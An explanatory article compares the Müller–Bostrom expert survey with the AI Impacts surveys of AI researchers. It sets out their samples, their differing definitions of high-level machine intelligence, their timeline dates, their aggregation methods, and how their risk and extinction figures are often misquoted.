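# The Müller and Bostrom survey and the AI Impacts surveys: what each asked, what each found, and how they are confused

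## The surveys and the people who answered them

The Müller–Bostrom survey and the AI Impacts surveys are separate projects that recorded when AI researchers expect machines to match human ability across the board, and whether they expect the result to be good or bad for humanity. Articles and talks often confuse them, crediting a date from one project to the other or placing it next to a risk figure that different people gave in a different year.

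The two projects are easy to confuse. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, philosophers then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, sent out their questionnaire in 2012 and 2013. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) four times since 2016, each time under Katja Grace. The projects are separate but connected. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018), the paper on the first AI Impacts survey, thanked Bostrom for inspiring the work, and three of its five authors gave his institute as their affiliation. Both projects ask about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) but define it differently. The dates can also cause confusion, because "the 2016 survey" can mean either the AI Impacts survey conducted that spring or the book chapter in which Müller and Bostrom published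 answers from 2012 and 2013.

| Survey | Run by | Fieldwork | Invited | Replies | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller–Bostrom | Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, Oxford | November 2012 to May 2013 | 549 people in four groups | 170 (31%) | Short version 2014; book chapter 2016; arXiv August 2025 |
| AI Impacts 2016 | AI Impacts, with researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute | 3 May to 28 June 2016 | 1,634 authors from two venues | 352 (21%) | Journal, July 2018 |
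| AI Impacts 2022 | AI Impacts | 12 June to 3 August 2022 | About 4,271 authors from two venues | 738 (17%) | Web page, August 2022; journal, October 2025 |
| AI Impacts 2023 | AI Impacts, with researchers at Bonn and Oxford | 5 to 24 October 2023 | 18,459 authors from six venues | 2,778 (15%) | Preprint, January 2024; journal, October 2025 |
| AI Impacts 2024 | AI Impacts | 2024 | Not yet public | Not yet public | No results by early December 2026 |

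### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed four groups in turn for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They began in November 2012 with the participants of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI (PT-AI), which Müller had organised in Thessaloniki more than a year earlier. Of those 88 people, 43 replied. In December they polled the 111 people at two linked Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), the attempt to build machines with general rather than specialised abilities. They had organised one and hosted the other. They announced the poll at the conferences, and 72 people answered.

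The remaining two groups had no such tie to Müller and Bostrom. In April 2013 they wrote to the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence (EETN), a professional body of about 250 published researchers, and got 26 replies. In May they contacted the 100 most cited living authors in AI, according to Microsoft Academic Search. They called this group TOP100, and 29 answered.

In total, there were 170 replies from the 549 people contacted. There may have been slightly fewer distinct respondents, because anyone in two groups got one email but was counted in both.

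The two conference groups supplied 115 of the 170 replies, about two-thirds. Attendees knew who was writing to them, as Müller and Bostrom point out, so their response rates were higher, at 49% for PT-AI and 65% for AGI. In the other groups, 55 of 350 people replied, or 16%, which is close to the response rate AI Impacts gets from its much larger mailings.

Müller and Bostrom describe the PT-AI participants as mostly theorists, often critical of large claims for easy progress. They describe the AGI participants as mostly doing technical work and committed to the view that the field should return to general intelligence as its goal. The AGI group was the largest, with 42% of all replies, so any figure for "all respondents" most heavily reflects the answers of people who chose to attend a conference about building general AI. The group that best fits the phrase "leading AI experts" contributed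 29 answers. Overall, 107 respondents gave computer science as their home discipline, 20 gave philosophy and 14 gave psychology or cognitive science.

Müller and Bostrom worried about who had not responded. Someone who thinks HLMI is unlikely, or that the idea is confused, has little reason to fill in a questionnaire about when it will arrive. Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who wrote *What Computers Can't Do* and a keynote speaker at the Thessaloniki conference, expressed this attitude to them and let them print his words: "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." He added that talk of imminent superintelligence showed no understanding of the failure of all work in AI.

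To find out what non-respondents thought, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 of them at random, 11 from PT-AI and 17 from TOP100, and urged them by personal email to respond. They left out the AGI group, which they thought was already biased the other way, and EETN, where they had only a mailing list and could not tell who had answered. Three more people replied, one from PT-AI and two from TOP100.

They then compared these replies with each group's median and mean, two kinds of average that matter for almost every number in both projects. If three people answer 2035, 2045 and 2145, the median is the middle answer, 2045, and the mean is the sum divided by three, 2075. The one late answer puts the mean thirty years after the median. If that answer had been 2500 instead, the median would still be 2045. Questions about future dates tend to produce lopsided answers like these. Müller and Bostrom's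 form offered years from 2012 to 5000, so an extreme answer could only be a late one.

The extra PT-AI respondent expected HLMI earlier than that group's mean but later than its median. The two from TOP100 expected it earlier than both their group's mean and median. Müller and Bostrom concluded that these answers did not support the worry that non-respondents would have given later dates, but they granted that the sample was too small for a confident judgement. Even that cautious conclusion has little evidence behind it, because 25 of the 28 people still did not answer, and anyone with Dreyfus's objection would surely be among the least likely to answer a polite email.

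### AI Impacts and the conference authors

Grace and her collaborators chose people by where they had published. Most machine-learning research is published at conferences, so a leading conference's author list is a fair record of who is active in the field. For the 2016 survey, they contacted everyone with a paper at the 2015 meetings of NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, two of the most selective machine-learning conferences, and 352 of the 1,634 researchers replied. In 2022 they used the same two conferences but contacted only a random half of the authors, because another research team was surveying the other half. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports 738 replies, some of them partial, from the roughly 4,271 people contacted.

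A rule of this kind stops the organisers from picking the experts themselves, but it also brings in many junior people. The median respondent in 2016 had been in the field for six years, whereas Müller and Bostrom describe their TOP100 as senior and older than the average academic. Two surveys of "AI experts" may therefore report the views of people a generation apart.

The 2016 team also acknowledged that NIPS and ICML authors represent machine learning better than AI as a whole. In 2023 AI Impacts expanded the survey to six venues by adding the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that the team collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. Of these addresses, 1,607 bounced or failed, which left 18,459 that worked, and 2,778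 people replied.

Because the venues changed, differences between the 2022 and 2023 answers might only reflect a change in who was answering. The team checked this by looking separately at the 2023 participants who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, 58% of the total, and found their opinions very similar to those of the full sample.

The 2023 survey was, as far as its organisers knew, the largest survey of AI researchers at the time. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method, Grace mentions a 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues that was 53% larger, though its response rate was 4%.

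Early in the 2023 survey, the team offered 5% of the addresses $50, or the same amount to charity, and offered another 5% nothing. The group offered money responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone, including those first offered nothing. The median respondent took about 16 minutes to complete the survey.

They also kept the invitation vague so that people's views on the subject would not affect whether they took part. The 2023 email gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Müller and Bostrom's letter to the TOP100, by contrast, asked about the impacts of intelligent machines and announced that the results would go into Bostrom's forthcoming book *Superintelligence*, so recipients could guess a good deal about the senders' interests.

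AI Impacts' emails did include some of the organisers' names and affiliations and links to earlier rounds, so a curious recipient could work out what to expect. In 2022 Grace tried several combinations of names and logos, including the Future of Humanity Institute's, and saw no systematic difference in response rates. She does not present this as a careful experiment, since she was changing other parts of the email at the same time.

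Fifteen per cent is still a small share of the people invited, and some kinds of researcher were more likely to respond than others. After the 2023 round, the team looked up public details for 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. Industry researchers were only 61% as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents, and women 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations replied at 69% of the base rate. The sample therefore tilts towards academics and less cited people, whereas Müller and Bostrom's TOP100 tilts towards highly cited people by design. It is disputed whether these imbalances affect the answers about danger.

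Müller and Bostrom asked every respondent the same four questions. The AI Impacts surveys have too many questions for one person to answer, so each respondent gets a random subset. In 2023 the team had 1,714 usable forecasts for the arrival of HLMI and 774 for the full automation of labor, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Each narrower task, such as folding laundry, drew about 250 estimates. It is therefore wrong to write that 2,778 researchers, the survey's total sample, predicted a given date.

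On average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it, excluding demographic, free-response and follow-up questions, so the smaller counts do not mean that people refused to answer. In 2023, 95% of respondents finished the survey, compared with 73% (536 of 738) in 2022.

### How the results reached print

Müller and Bostrom's results come from a single round of questions but have been published three times. A short version appeared in the magazine *AI Matters* in 2014, with the subtitle "A poll among experts". The full paper, subtitled "A survey of expert opinion", followed in 2016 as a chapter in a Springer volume that Müller edited. The paper was posted to the preprint server arXiv in August 2025, more than twelve years after the last group was invited to take part, so a reader who finds that copy first could easily mistake it for new work.

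The AI Impacts papers are also easy to confuse. The 2016 survey was already drawing wide attention in 2017, but the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* didn't publish it until July 2018. For the 2023 survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) posted a preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* in January 2024 and revised it that April. The same journal published the final version in October 2025, with Julia Sandkühler now listed second. "Grace, Stewart et al. 2024" and "Grace, Sandkühler et al. 2025" therefore report the same survey, with answers from October 2023. The journal version also covers the 2022 survey, which AI Impacts had previously reported mainly on its own website.

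Results from the 2024 survey had still not appeared by early December 2026. AlexChalk (2025) asked for newer surveys than Grace's in a forum post, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and on 30 July 2025 Grace replied that the 2024 results should be out soon. She also described them as "coming soon" in her FAQ, written around the time the journal published the 2023 paper. In March 2026 the creator of *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), a Manifold betting market on the next survey's risk figure, was extending its deadline to wait for them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field from April of that year, includes no AI Impacts results later than the 2023 round.

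Grace has mentioned only a few details about the 2024 sample. She added a link where people who declined could explain why, and a handful out of tens of thousands used it, so the survey evidently went to at least about as many people as the year before. Until the rest is published, the most recent opinions available from the series are from October 2023.

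## What the surveys asked about human-level AI, and the dates they produced

The two projects set very different thresholds for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Müller and Bostrom defined it as any system able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". In the AI Impacts surveys, Grace and colleagues told respondents that HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".

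A system that could do 70% of the world's jobs about as well as the average person who holds them would be an HLMI by Müller and Bostrom's definition, even if it could not do the other jobs at all and cost twice that person's pay to run. It would fail every part of the AI Impacts definition, which requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Any machine that meets the AI Impacts definition also meets the older one, so a consistent person cannot give the AI Impacts version an earlier date. How much later they put it depends on how long they expect the last and hardest tasks to take to automate.

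Müller and Bostrom chose loose wording because they wanted to describe what a machine can do. They also wanted to avoid the phrase "human-level", which they thought put people off, and labels such as "singularity" that belong to a particular camp. This left some terms vague. One expert wrote back that they could not say what a typical human is. Müller and Bostrom also came to think that they should have explained "most professions", which could mean most of the job titles on a list or the jobs that most working people do.

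The 2016 AI Impacts survey used a deliberately stricter version of this definition. According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the researchers feared that earlier respondents had taken HLMI to mean a fairly low level of performance. They also told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to think about what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. In their paper on the survey, Grace and colleagues note that, other things being equal, surveys with a less demanding definition should produce earlier dates.

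Both projects told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so all the HLMI dates below depend on that condition.

### Where "2040–2050" comes from

Müller and Bostrom asked respondents by what year they thought there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% probability that HLMI exists. For each probability, respondents could pick a year or tick "never". The medians were as follows.

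| Group | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| EETN | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| TOP100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All respondents | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The pooled median date for a 50% chance of HLMI is 2040, but Müller and Bostrom write in their abstract that the median respondent saw a one in two chance "around 2040-2050". They do not explain the range, though its ends match the earliest and latest of the four group medians. The AGI conference group, which supplied the most replies, also had a median of 2040.

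The most cited researchers, the TOP100 group, gave 2050 as their 50% date for human-level AI. The table in AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a page last updated in 2024, instead lists 2022, 2040 and 2075 for TOP100. Those are the pooled medians, so the table's 50% date for TOP100 is ten years too early.

"2040–2050" is not a confidence interval, though it looks like one. A confidence interval would show how far the result might have moved if a different sample of people had answered. The range also doesn't mean that respondents predicted HLMI would arrive in the 2040s. A 50% date of 2040 leaves half the probability for later years, or for never. The pooled medians put the probability of HLMI at 10% by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. If the rise from 2040 to 2075 is spread evenly, the decade from 2040 to 2050 gets only about 11%, close to the probability that HLMI would exist by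 2022.

The mean 50% date was 2081, more than forty years after the median of 2040, because a few people gave very late years. Two writers could therefore quote different dates from the same answers and both correctly call theirs the average.

Both figures leave out everyone who ticked "never". Only two people did so for the 10% level and seven for the 50% level, too few to affect the results much, but 28 (16.5%) did so for the 90% level. If Müller and Bostrom had counted those 28 answers as later than any named year, the median would have moved about fourteen places down the list, and the 90% date would probably have been later than 2075. Someone who ticked "never" for the 90% level could still have thought HLMI likely, but never 90% likely.

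### The AI Impacts dates

AI Impacts asked about human-level AI in two main ways. Some respondents got the HLMI question, which is about tasks. Others got a question about the full automation of labor (FAOL), which applies the same standard to whole occupations.

| Survey | HLMI, 10% | HLMI, 50% | FAOL, 10% | FAOL, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
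| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

Two of these dates also appear in slightly different versions. The 2016 figure for FAOL is sometimes 2138, because the paper on that survey gives 120 years in its abstract and 122 in its text. Early reports of the 2022 survey put HLMI in 2059 because they follow *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022), a post that gave a preliminary forecast of 37 years the day after the survey closed. The journal paper gives 2060 but still describes the forecast as 37 years away, so the difference looks like rounding.

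Grace also wrote that the timeline had shortened by about eight years since 2016. She was counting the years remaining until the forecast date, which had fallen from 45 to 37. The date had moved by only two years, from 2061 to 2059.

The forecast date for human-level AI moved from 2060 to 2047 in little more than a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. Grace and colleagues tested the change among people who had answered in the same format and found it was very unlikely to be due to chance. But across the 32 specific tasks in both surveys, such as folding laundry or writing a bestseller, the 50% date moved only one year earlier on average.

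### How AI Impacts combines the answers

AI Impacts randomly assigns each respondent one of two framings. In the fixed-probabilities framing, which Müller and Bostrom also used, respondents estimate how many years it will take for the chance of a milestone being reached to hit 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years framing, they estimate the chance that the milestone will be reached within set periods, which for HLMI are 10, 20 and 40 years.

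The fixed-years framing reliably produces later dates, although logically the choice of framing should make no difference. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reports the raw answers from 2023. In the fixed-probabilities half, the median respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance within 20 years. In the fixed-years half, the median chance within 20 years was 30%, and it reached 50% only at 40 years. The 2016 team found no clear guidance on which framing is more accurate, so they averaged over the two, and the same method was used in later rounds.

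To build the aggregate forecast, the team fits a smooth rising curve from the gamma distribution family to each person's three pairs of years and probabilities. The curve gives that person's estimated probability for every year, including years they never mentioned. The team then averages these probabilities across people for each year. The 50% date is the year when the average reaches 50%.

This date differs from the median respondent's date. Suppose three people put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 95%, 45% and 10%. The average is 50%, so the aggregate forecast gives 2047, although two of the three think HLMI will probably take longer. So the 2023 result does not mean that half of researchers expect HLMI by 2047.

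Averaging probabilities lets the team include people who answered "never". In 2023 it recorded such answers as 100 million years, so they add almost nothing to the averaged probability in any year that matters and lower the curve. Averaging the years themselves would give a useless figure, since the mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL, among those who gave years, was about 784,000 years.

The aggregation method has a large effect on the date given for a 90% chance of HLMI. AI Impacts' aggregate forecast puts it at 2186, whereas the median answer in the fixed-probabilities half was 50 years, or 2073. Part of the difference comes from including the fixed-years answers, and part from averaging in people whose curves rise very slowly.

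Adamczewski also objects to the gamma curve, which has too few parameters to pass through all three of a respondent's points and sometimes misses one badly. But when he replaced it with curves that fit exactly, the combined result barely changed. The choice between averaging the curves and taking their median mattered much more, and he had very little confidence that either was better.

### Why the two AI Impacts questions disagree

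The 50% date for FAOL was 75 years later than the one for HLMI in 2016, 104 years later in 2022 and 69 years later in 2023. These gaps are very hard to make sense of, because an occupation is a collection of tasks. Once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every occupation too, so FAOL should come no later than HLMI. In 2016 respondents even expected HLMI to come before the automation of their own job, with median answers in the fixed-probabilities framing of 40 years for HLMI and 50 for AI researchers.

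The gap was even wider among people who gave probabilities. In 2016, their median estimate was a 10% chance of HLMI within 20 years and a 0.01% chance of FAOL.

Grace and colleagues say they do not know the reason, but they point to two differences in the questionnaire. One is that only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume no major disruption to science. That might account for some delay, though respondents would have to expect a great deal of disruption for it to add seventy years.

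The other difference, that respondents dated individual occupations before they reached FAOL, seems a more promising explanation. They estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers could be automated, then named an occupation they thought would be among the last and gave a date for that too. In 2016 the median date for this last occupation was 100 years away, and for FAOL it was 90. People who had just thought about a job they expected to be among the last automated apparently gave much the same answer for all jobs together, while those asked about HLMI had no such prompt. The survey provides no test of this explanation, because everyone who answered the FAOL question had answered the questions about individual occupations first.

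In a third set of questions, respondents estimated how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they started working in it. If progress continued at the same speed, the median estimate implied reaching human level 19 years from 2023, close to the 24 years for HLMI, compared with 93 for FAOL. This is only a rough check, since human-level ability in one research area is far from human-level ability at everything.

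Adamczewski treats HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and combines them, which gives a 50% date of 2073. He does this because he thinks readers otherwise choose the date they like. Of seven articles he found that cited either 2023 figure, six gave only the HLMI date and none gave only the FAOL date.

### The closest comparison

Müller and Bostrom's date of 2040 is a plain median of answers in the fixed-probabilities framing. The AI Impacts headline dates come from averaged curves, about half of which come from the fixed-years framing. A fairer comparison would use only plain medians from the fixed-probabilities framing, which both projects used.

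In the 2016 survey, that median was 40 years, which AI Impacts gives as 2057. For 2023, Adamczewski's figure is 20 years, or 2043. The closest thing to a continuous series is therefore 2040 from the 2012–13 survey, 2057 from 2016 and 2043 from 2023.

A harder definition should produce later dates, so it may explain some of the jump from 2040 to 2057. The surveys cannot show how much, because the respondents changed too, and forecasts can differ greatly between groups of respondents. In the 2016 survey, the aggregate forecast put HLMI 30 years away among people who had been undergraduates in Asia and 74 years away among those who had been undergraduates in North America.

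The 2023 paper also reports a separate aggregate forecast for each framing, 17 years for fixed probabilities and 34 for fixed years. Seventeen years from 2023 is 2040, which some articles give as the survey's main result. That year is also Müller and Bostrom's pooled median, so a reader could easily conclude that expert opinion had not changed in a decade.

The two surveys' shared date of 2040 is a coincidence, because the 2023 respondents were dating a much more demanding achievement and their 2040 is a point on an averaged curve. The plain median of the same answers is 2043. Giving the same year a decade later also means expecting a shorter wait. Müller and Bostrom's respondents thought an even chance of HLMI was 27 or 28 years away, while the 2023 group thought it was 17 years away.

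### From HLMI to superintelligence

Both projects also asked what would happen after human-level AI. In their third question, Müller and Bostrom asked how likely it was that there would be machines that greatly surpassed every human in most professions within 2 years and within 30 years of HLMI. AI Impacts asked about machines "vastly better than humans at all professions", and counted being vastly cheaper as one way to qualify. The median probabilities are given below.

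| Respondents | Within 2 years of HLMI | Within 30 years of HLMI |
|---|---|---|
| Müller–Bostrom, all | 10% | 75% |
| PT-AI | 10% | 60% |
| AGI | 15% | 90% |
| EETN | 5% | 55% |
| TOP100 | 5% | 50% |
| AI Impacts 2016 | 10% | 50% |
| AI Impacts 2022 and 2023 | 10% | 60% |

The projects agree on the probability of a very fast transition to superintelligence, with a pooled median of 10% in every survey. They differ on the longer period, and most of that difference seems to come from the AGI conference group, whose median was 90%. The other three groups gave 50% to 60%, as did the AI Impacts respondents. Müller and Bostrom write in their abstract that experts expect superintelligence less than 30 years after HLMI. This fairly summarizes the pooled median of 75%, but the most cited researchers thought it no more likely than not.

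The two surveys agree less closely than they appear to, because their questions differ. AI Impacts asked its respondents to start from a more capable machine, which makes the next step shorter, but that step has to cover all professions instead of most, as in Müller and Bostrom's survey.

### How the dates have aged

The most recent of these answers are three years old, and newer surveys are not direct updates of them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers that a panel gave in April and May 2026. The median expert gave 2050 for artificial general intelligence, and the median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record of prediction, gave 2047. Readers may wrongly compare these dates with the earlier results, because 2050 is the end of Müller and Bostrom's range and 2047 matches AI Impacts' 2023 date for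 HLMI.

The panel was asked a different question: when most of its members would agree that AGI exists, assuming this happens before 2100. To count as AGI, a system must be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The definition doesn't require robots that can wire houses or perform surgery. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would reach this agreement before 2100. Allowing for the other 20% would move the experts' 50% date from 2050 to the late 2050s, judging by their 75% date of 2065.

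There were already signs that the panel was too cautious about the near future. Its median forecast was that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert up to 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR had measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked when AI would be able to take a list of long-unsolved mathematical problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and solve one "without more input from humans". VentureBeat reported the answer as 27 years, or about 2050. This was three years later than the date for HLMI, although a machine that could do every task could presumably solve such a problem.

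On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of computer-checkable code and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day. OpenAI had released a solution to another of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September.

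The Riemann proof does not quite meet the survey's wording, because the machine did not work alone. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Alpöge guided the search, starting from a simpler setting, and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. A 50% date also allows for earlier success, so one result cannot prove the forecast wrong. Still, a person and a machine together solved the most famous problem on the list 24 years before the respondents' date for a machine working alone.

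## What the surveys found about the risk to humanity

Both projects asked almost the same question about whether human-level AI would be good or bad for humanity. They asked respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad and extremely bad.

Every figure from this question depends on the assumption that HLMI will be built. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that HLMI is ever built, and a 10% chance that it turns out extremely badly if it is. They should answer 10%, although they put the overall chance of an HLMI disaster at 5%. The two projects' respondents were also imagining different machines, since the AI Impacts definition of HLMI is much more demanding than Müller and Bostrom's.

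The label on the worst outcome changed too. Müller and Bostrom called it "Extremely bad (existential catastrophe)", while AI Impacts has used "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" since 2016. "Existential catastrophe" is a term from Bostrom's work, where it covers extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The questionnaire did not define it, so respondents who had not read him had to guess what it meant. "Human extinction" is clearer, but the "e.g." makes it only an example, so respondents could also include anything they thought comparably bad.

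### Where "one in three" comes from

Müller and Bostrom write in their abstract that experts see about a one in three chance of a bad or extremely bad result. The exact figure is 31%, the sum of the mean probabilities for "on balance bad" (13%) and "extremely bad" (18%). It is therefore wrong to quote "one in three" as the chance of extinction, since even existential catastrophe, a broader category, received 18%. Respondents gave an average of 52% to the two good outcomes combined.

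The 31% is also easy to mistake for a figure about superintelligence. The question was about HLMI, a much lower level of ability, but the abstract gives the figure straight after a sentence on superintelligence, and the paper presents the results under the heading "The impact of superintelligence".

The four groups gave very different answers. The table shows their mean probabilities, with the two good outcomes combined.

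| Group | Replies | Good or extremely good | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad | Both bad outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 43 | 41% | 23% | 17% | 18% | 35% |
| AGI | 72 | 53% | 12% | 12% | 24% | 36% |
| EETN | 26 | 61% | 20% | 13% | 6% | 19% |
| TOP100 | 29 | 60% | 19% | 13% | 8% | 21% |
| All | 170 | 52% | 17% | 13% | 18% | 31% |

The most cited researchers put the chance of a bad or extremely bad result at about one in five. The pooled figure is higher mainly because of the AGI conference group, the largest of the four, whose answers contribute about 60% of the "extremely bad" average. That average would be 14% if all four groups counted equally, and 7% for EETN and TOP100 alone.

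Müller and Bostrom describe this as a difference between "theoretical" groups (PT-AI and AGI) and "technical" ones (EETN and TOP100). The labels are odd, since most AGI participants did technical work. PT-AI and AGI more obviously share a link to the two philosophers' own conferences. The AGI group got the questionnaire about ten days after two meetings, one on the impacts and risks of artificial general intelligence, so many of them had probably been thinking about the dangers recently.

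### Comparing means with means

The best-known AI Impacts risk figure is the median of 5% for "extremely bad" in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. Müller and Bostrom's 18% is a mean, and their paper gives no median for this question, so the fair comparison is with the AI Impacts means. Comparing the 18% with the 5% median makes researchers look far less worried than they were a decade earlier. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) lists both the mean and the median for the latest round.

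| Outcome | Müller–Bostrom, mean | AI Impacts 2022, mean | AI Impacts 2023, mean | AI Impacts 2023, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 24% | 24% | 23% | 10% |
| On balance good | 28% | 26% | 29% | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 17% | 18% | 21% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 13% | 17% | 18% | 15% |
| Extremely bad | 18% | 14% | 9% | 5% |

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the two bad outcomes added up to 27%, not far below Müller and Bostrom's 31%, but the extreme category was half as large as theirs. The 2022 survey's figures are easier to confuse with theirs because they also total 31% when *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (Grace 2023) adds the two means. Unlike in Müller and Bostrom's total, "on balance bad" is the larger part.

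Only means can be added this way. The five medians from 2023 sum to 75% rather than 100%, so adding the medians of 15% and 5% does not give the median researcher's probability of a bad result.

The fall from 18% to 9% doesn't show that experts have become less afraid of catastrophe. The EETN and TOP100 groups had no special tie to Müller and Bostrom, which makes them the closest match for the conference authors AI Impacts surveys. Their combined mean was 7%, slightly below the 9% from 2023. But the 7% comes from only 55 people, and the surveys used different definitions and labels, so the comparison can't establish a trend in either direction.

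Comparisons within the AI Impacts series are safer. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability given to an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 14% to 9% while the median stayed at 5%, which can happen when mostly the high answers change. The share of respondents who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. An unusual number of answers in 2022 were very high, with 9% of respondents putting the chance at 50% or more, up from 3% in 2016. A quarter of the 2022 respondents put the chance at zero.

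The median for "extremely bad" stayed at 5%, but the median for "extremely good" fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in the two later surveys.

### The questions about extinction

Because "extremely bad" could mean many things, AI Impacts added two direct questions in 2022 and a third in 2023. All three ask for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differ in the cause they name and in whether they set a time limit, and none tells respondents to assume HLMI. In 2023 each respondent got one of the three at random.

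| Cause named in the question | Time limit | Answers, 2023 | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The 10% is strange because losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could lead to extinction, so the narrower question should get the lower answer. The medians were also 5% and 10% in 2022, when only 149 people answered the general question and 162 answered the one about control. AI Impacts suggested at the time that the difference might be noise, since different people had answered each question, or might come from a known bias that makes a specific story feel more likely than a general one. Noise is a less convincing explanation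 now that the pattern has reappeared in a much larger sample.

Still, the gap is smaller than a doubling from 5% to 10% suggests. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% once half of a group answers 10% or more. That share was 47% for the general question and 51% for the one about control, so a difference of four percentage points was enough to double the median.

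In the abstract of their paper on the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues write that these shares of respondents gave "at least" a 10% chance, but in the results they write "greater than". "At least" must be right, because if 51% had given more than 10% on the control question, its median would have been above 10%.

Grace and colleagues call the answers mostly consistent, because the medians are all 5% or 10% and close to the 5% for "extremely bad". The means differ more, at about 14% to 19% on the extinction questions and 9% for "extremely bad", although nearly everyone who answered one kind of question also answered the other. Human extinction is surely an extremely bad outcome, so it should not be more probable than extremely bad outcomes as a whole. The extinction questions also cover disasters caused by AI short of HLMI, which might explain some of the difference. The format probably matters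 too, since people who divide probability among five boxes have less left for the last one.

Researchers also disagree widely, which an average doesn't show. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) compared chatbots' answers to the general question with the 1,321 researchers' answers. The middle 90% of the researchers' answers ran from 0% to 70%.

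### What "5%" and "38% to 51%" mean

Suppose five researchers put the chance of extinction at 0%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 28%. The median answer is 5%, the mean is 9%, and two of the five (40%) give at least a 10% chance. These figures are close to the real 2023 results for the "extremely bad" outcome. But it would be false to say that 5% of these researchers expect extinction. None of them does, because even the most worried thinks humanity will probably survive.

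Grace warns against this misreading in her post on the 2022 results. In that survey, 9% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 50% chance, and they come closer to expecting one.

"Between 38% and 51%" is the share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. The range is the spread across four differently worded questions, not a margin of error. The 38% comes from the five-outcome question, and the 41%, 47% and 51% in the table above come from the other three. An article about only the direct extinction questions should therefore say 41% to 51%.

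In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones. Even so, almost half of them gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

### The dispute over bias

In early 2024 Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported complaints from several researchers about the 2023 survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, had read the questions and declined to answer, much as Dreyfus had declined to take part in Müller and Bostrom's survey. He thought many of the questions were written from the viewpoint of people who already fear an AI catastrophe. He also objected to being told to assume that HLMI will exist, which not every researcher expects, and said that almost any answer given under that assumption could support an alarming conclusion.

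The assumption does not seem to explain the 5% median, because the general extinction question omits it and has the same median. More broadly, Dietterich doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis. That objection is harder to answer because AI Impacts did not ask them to justify their numbers.

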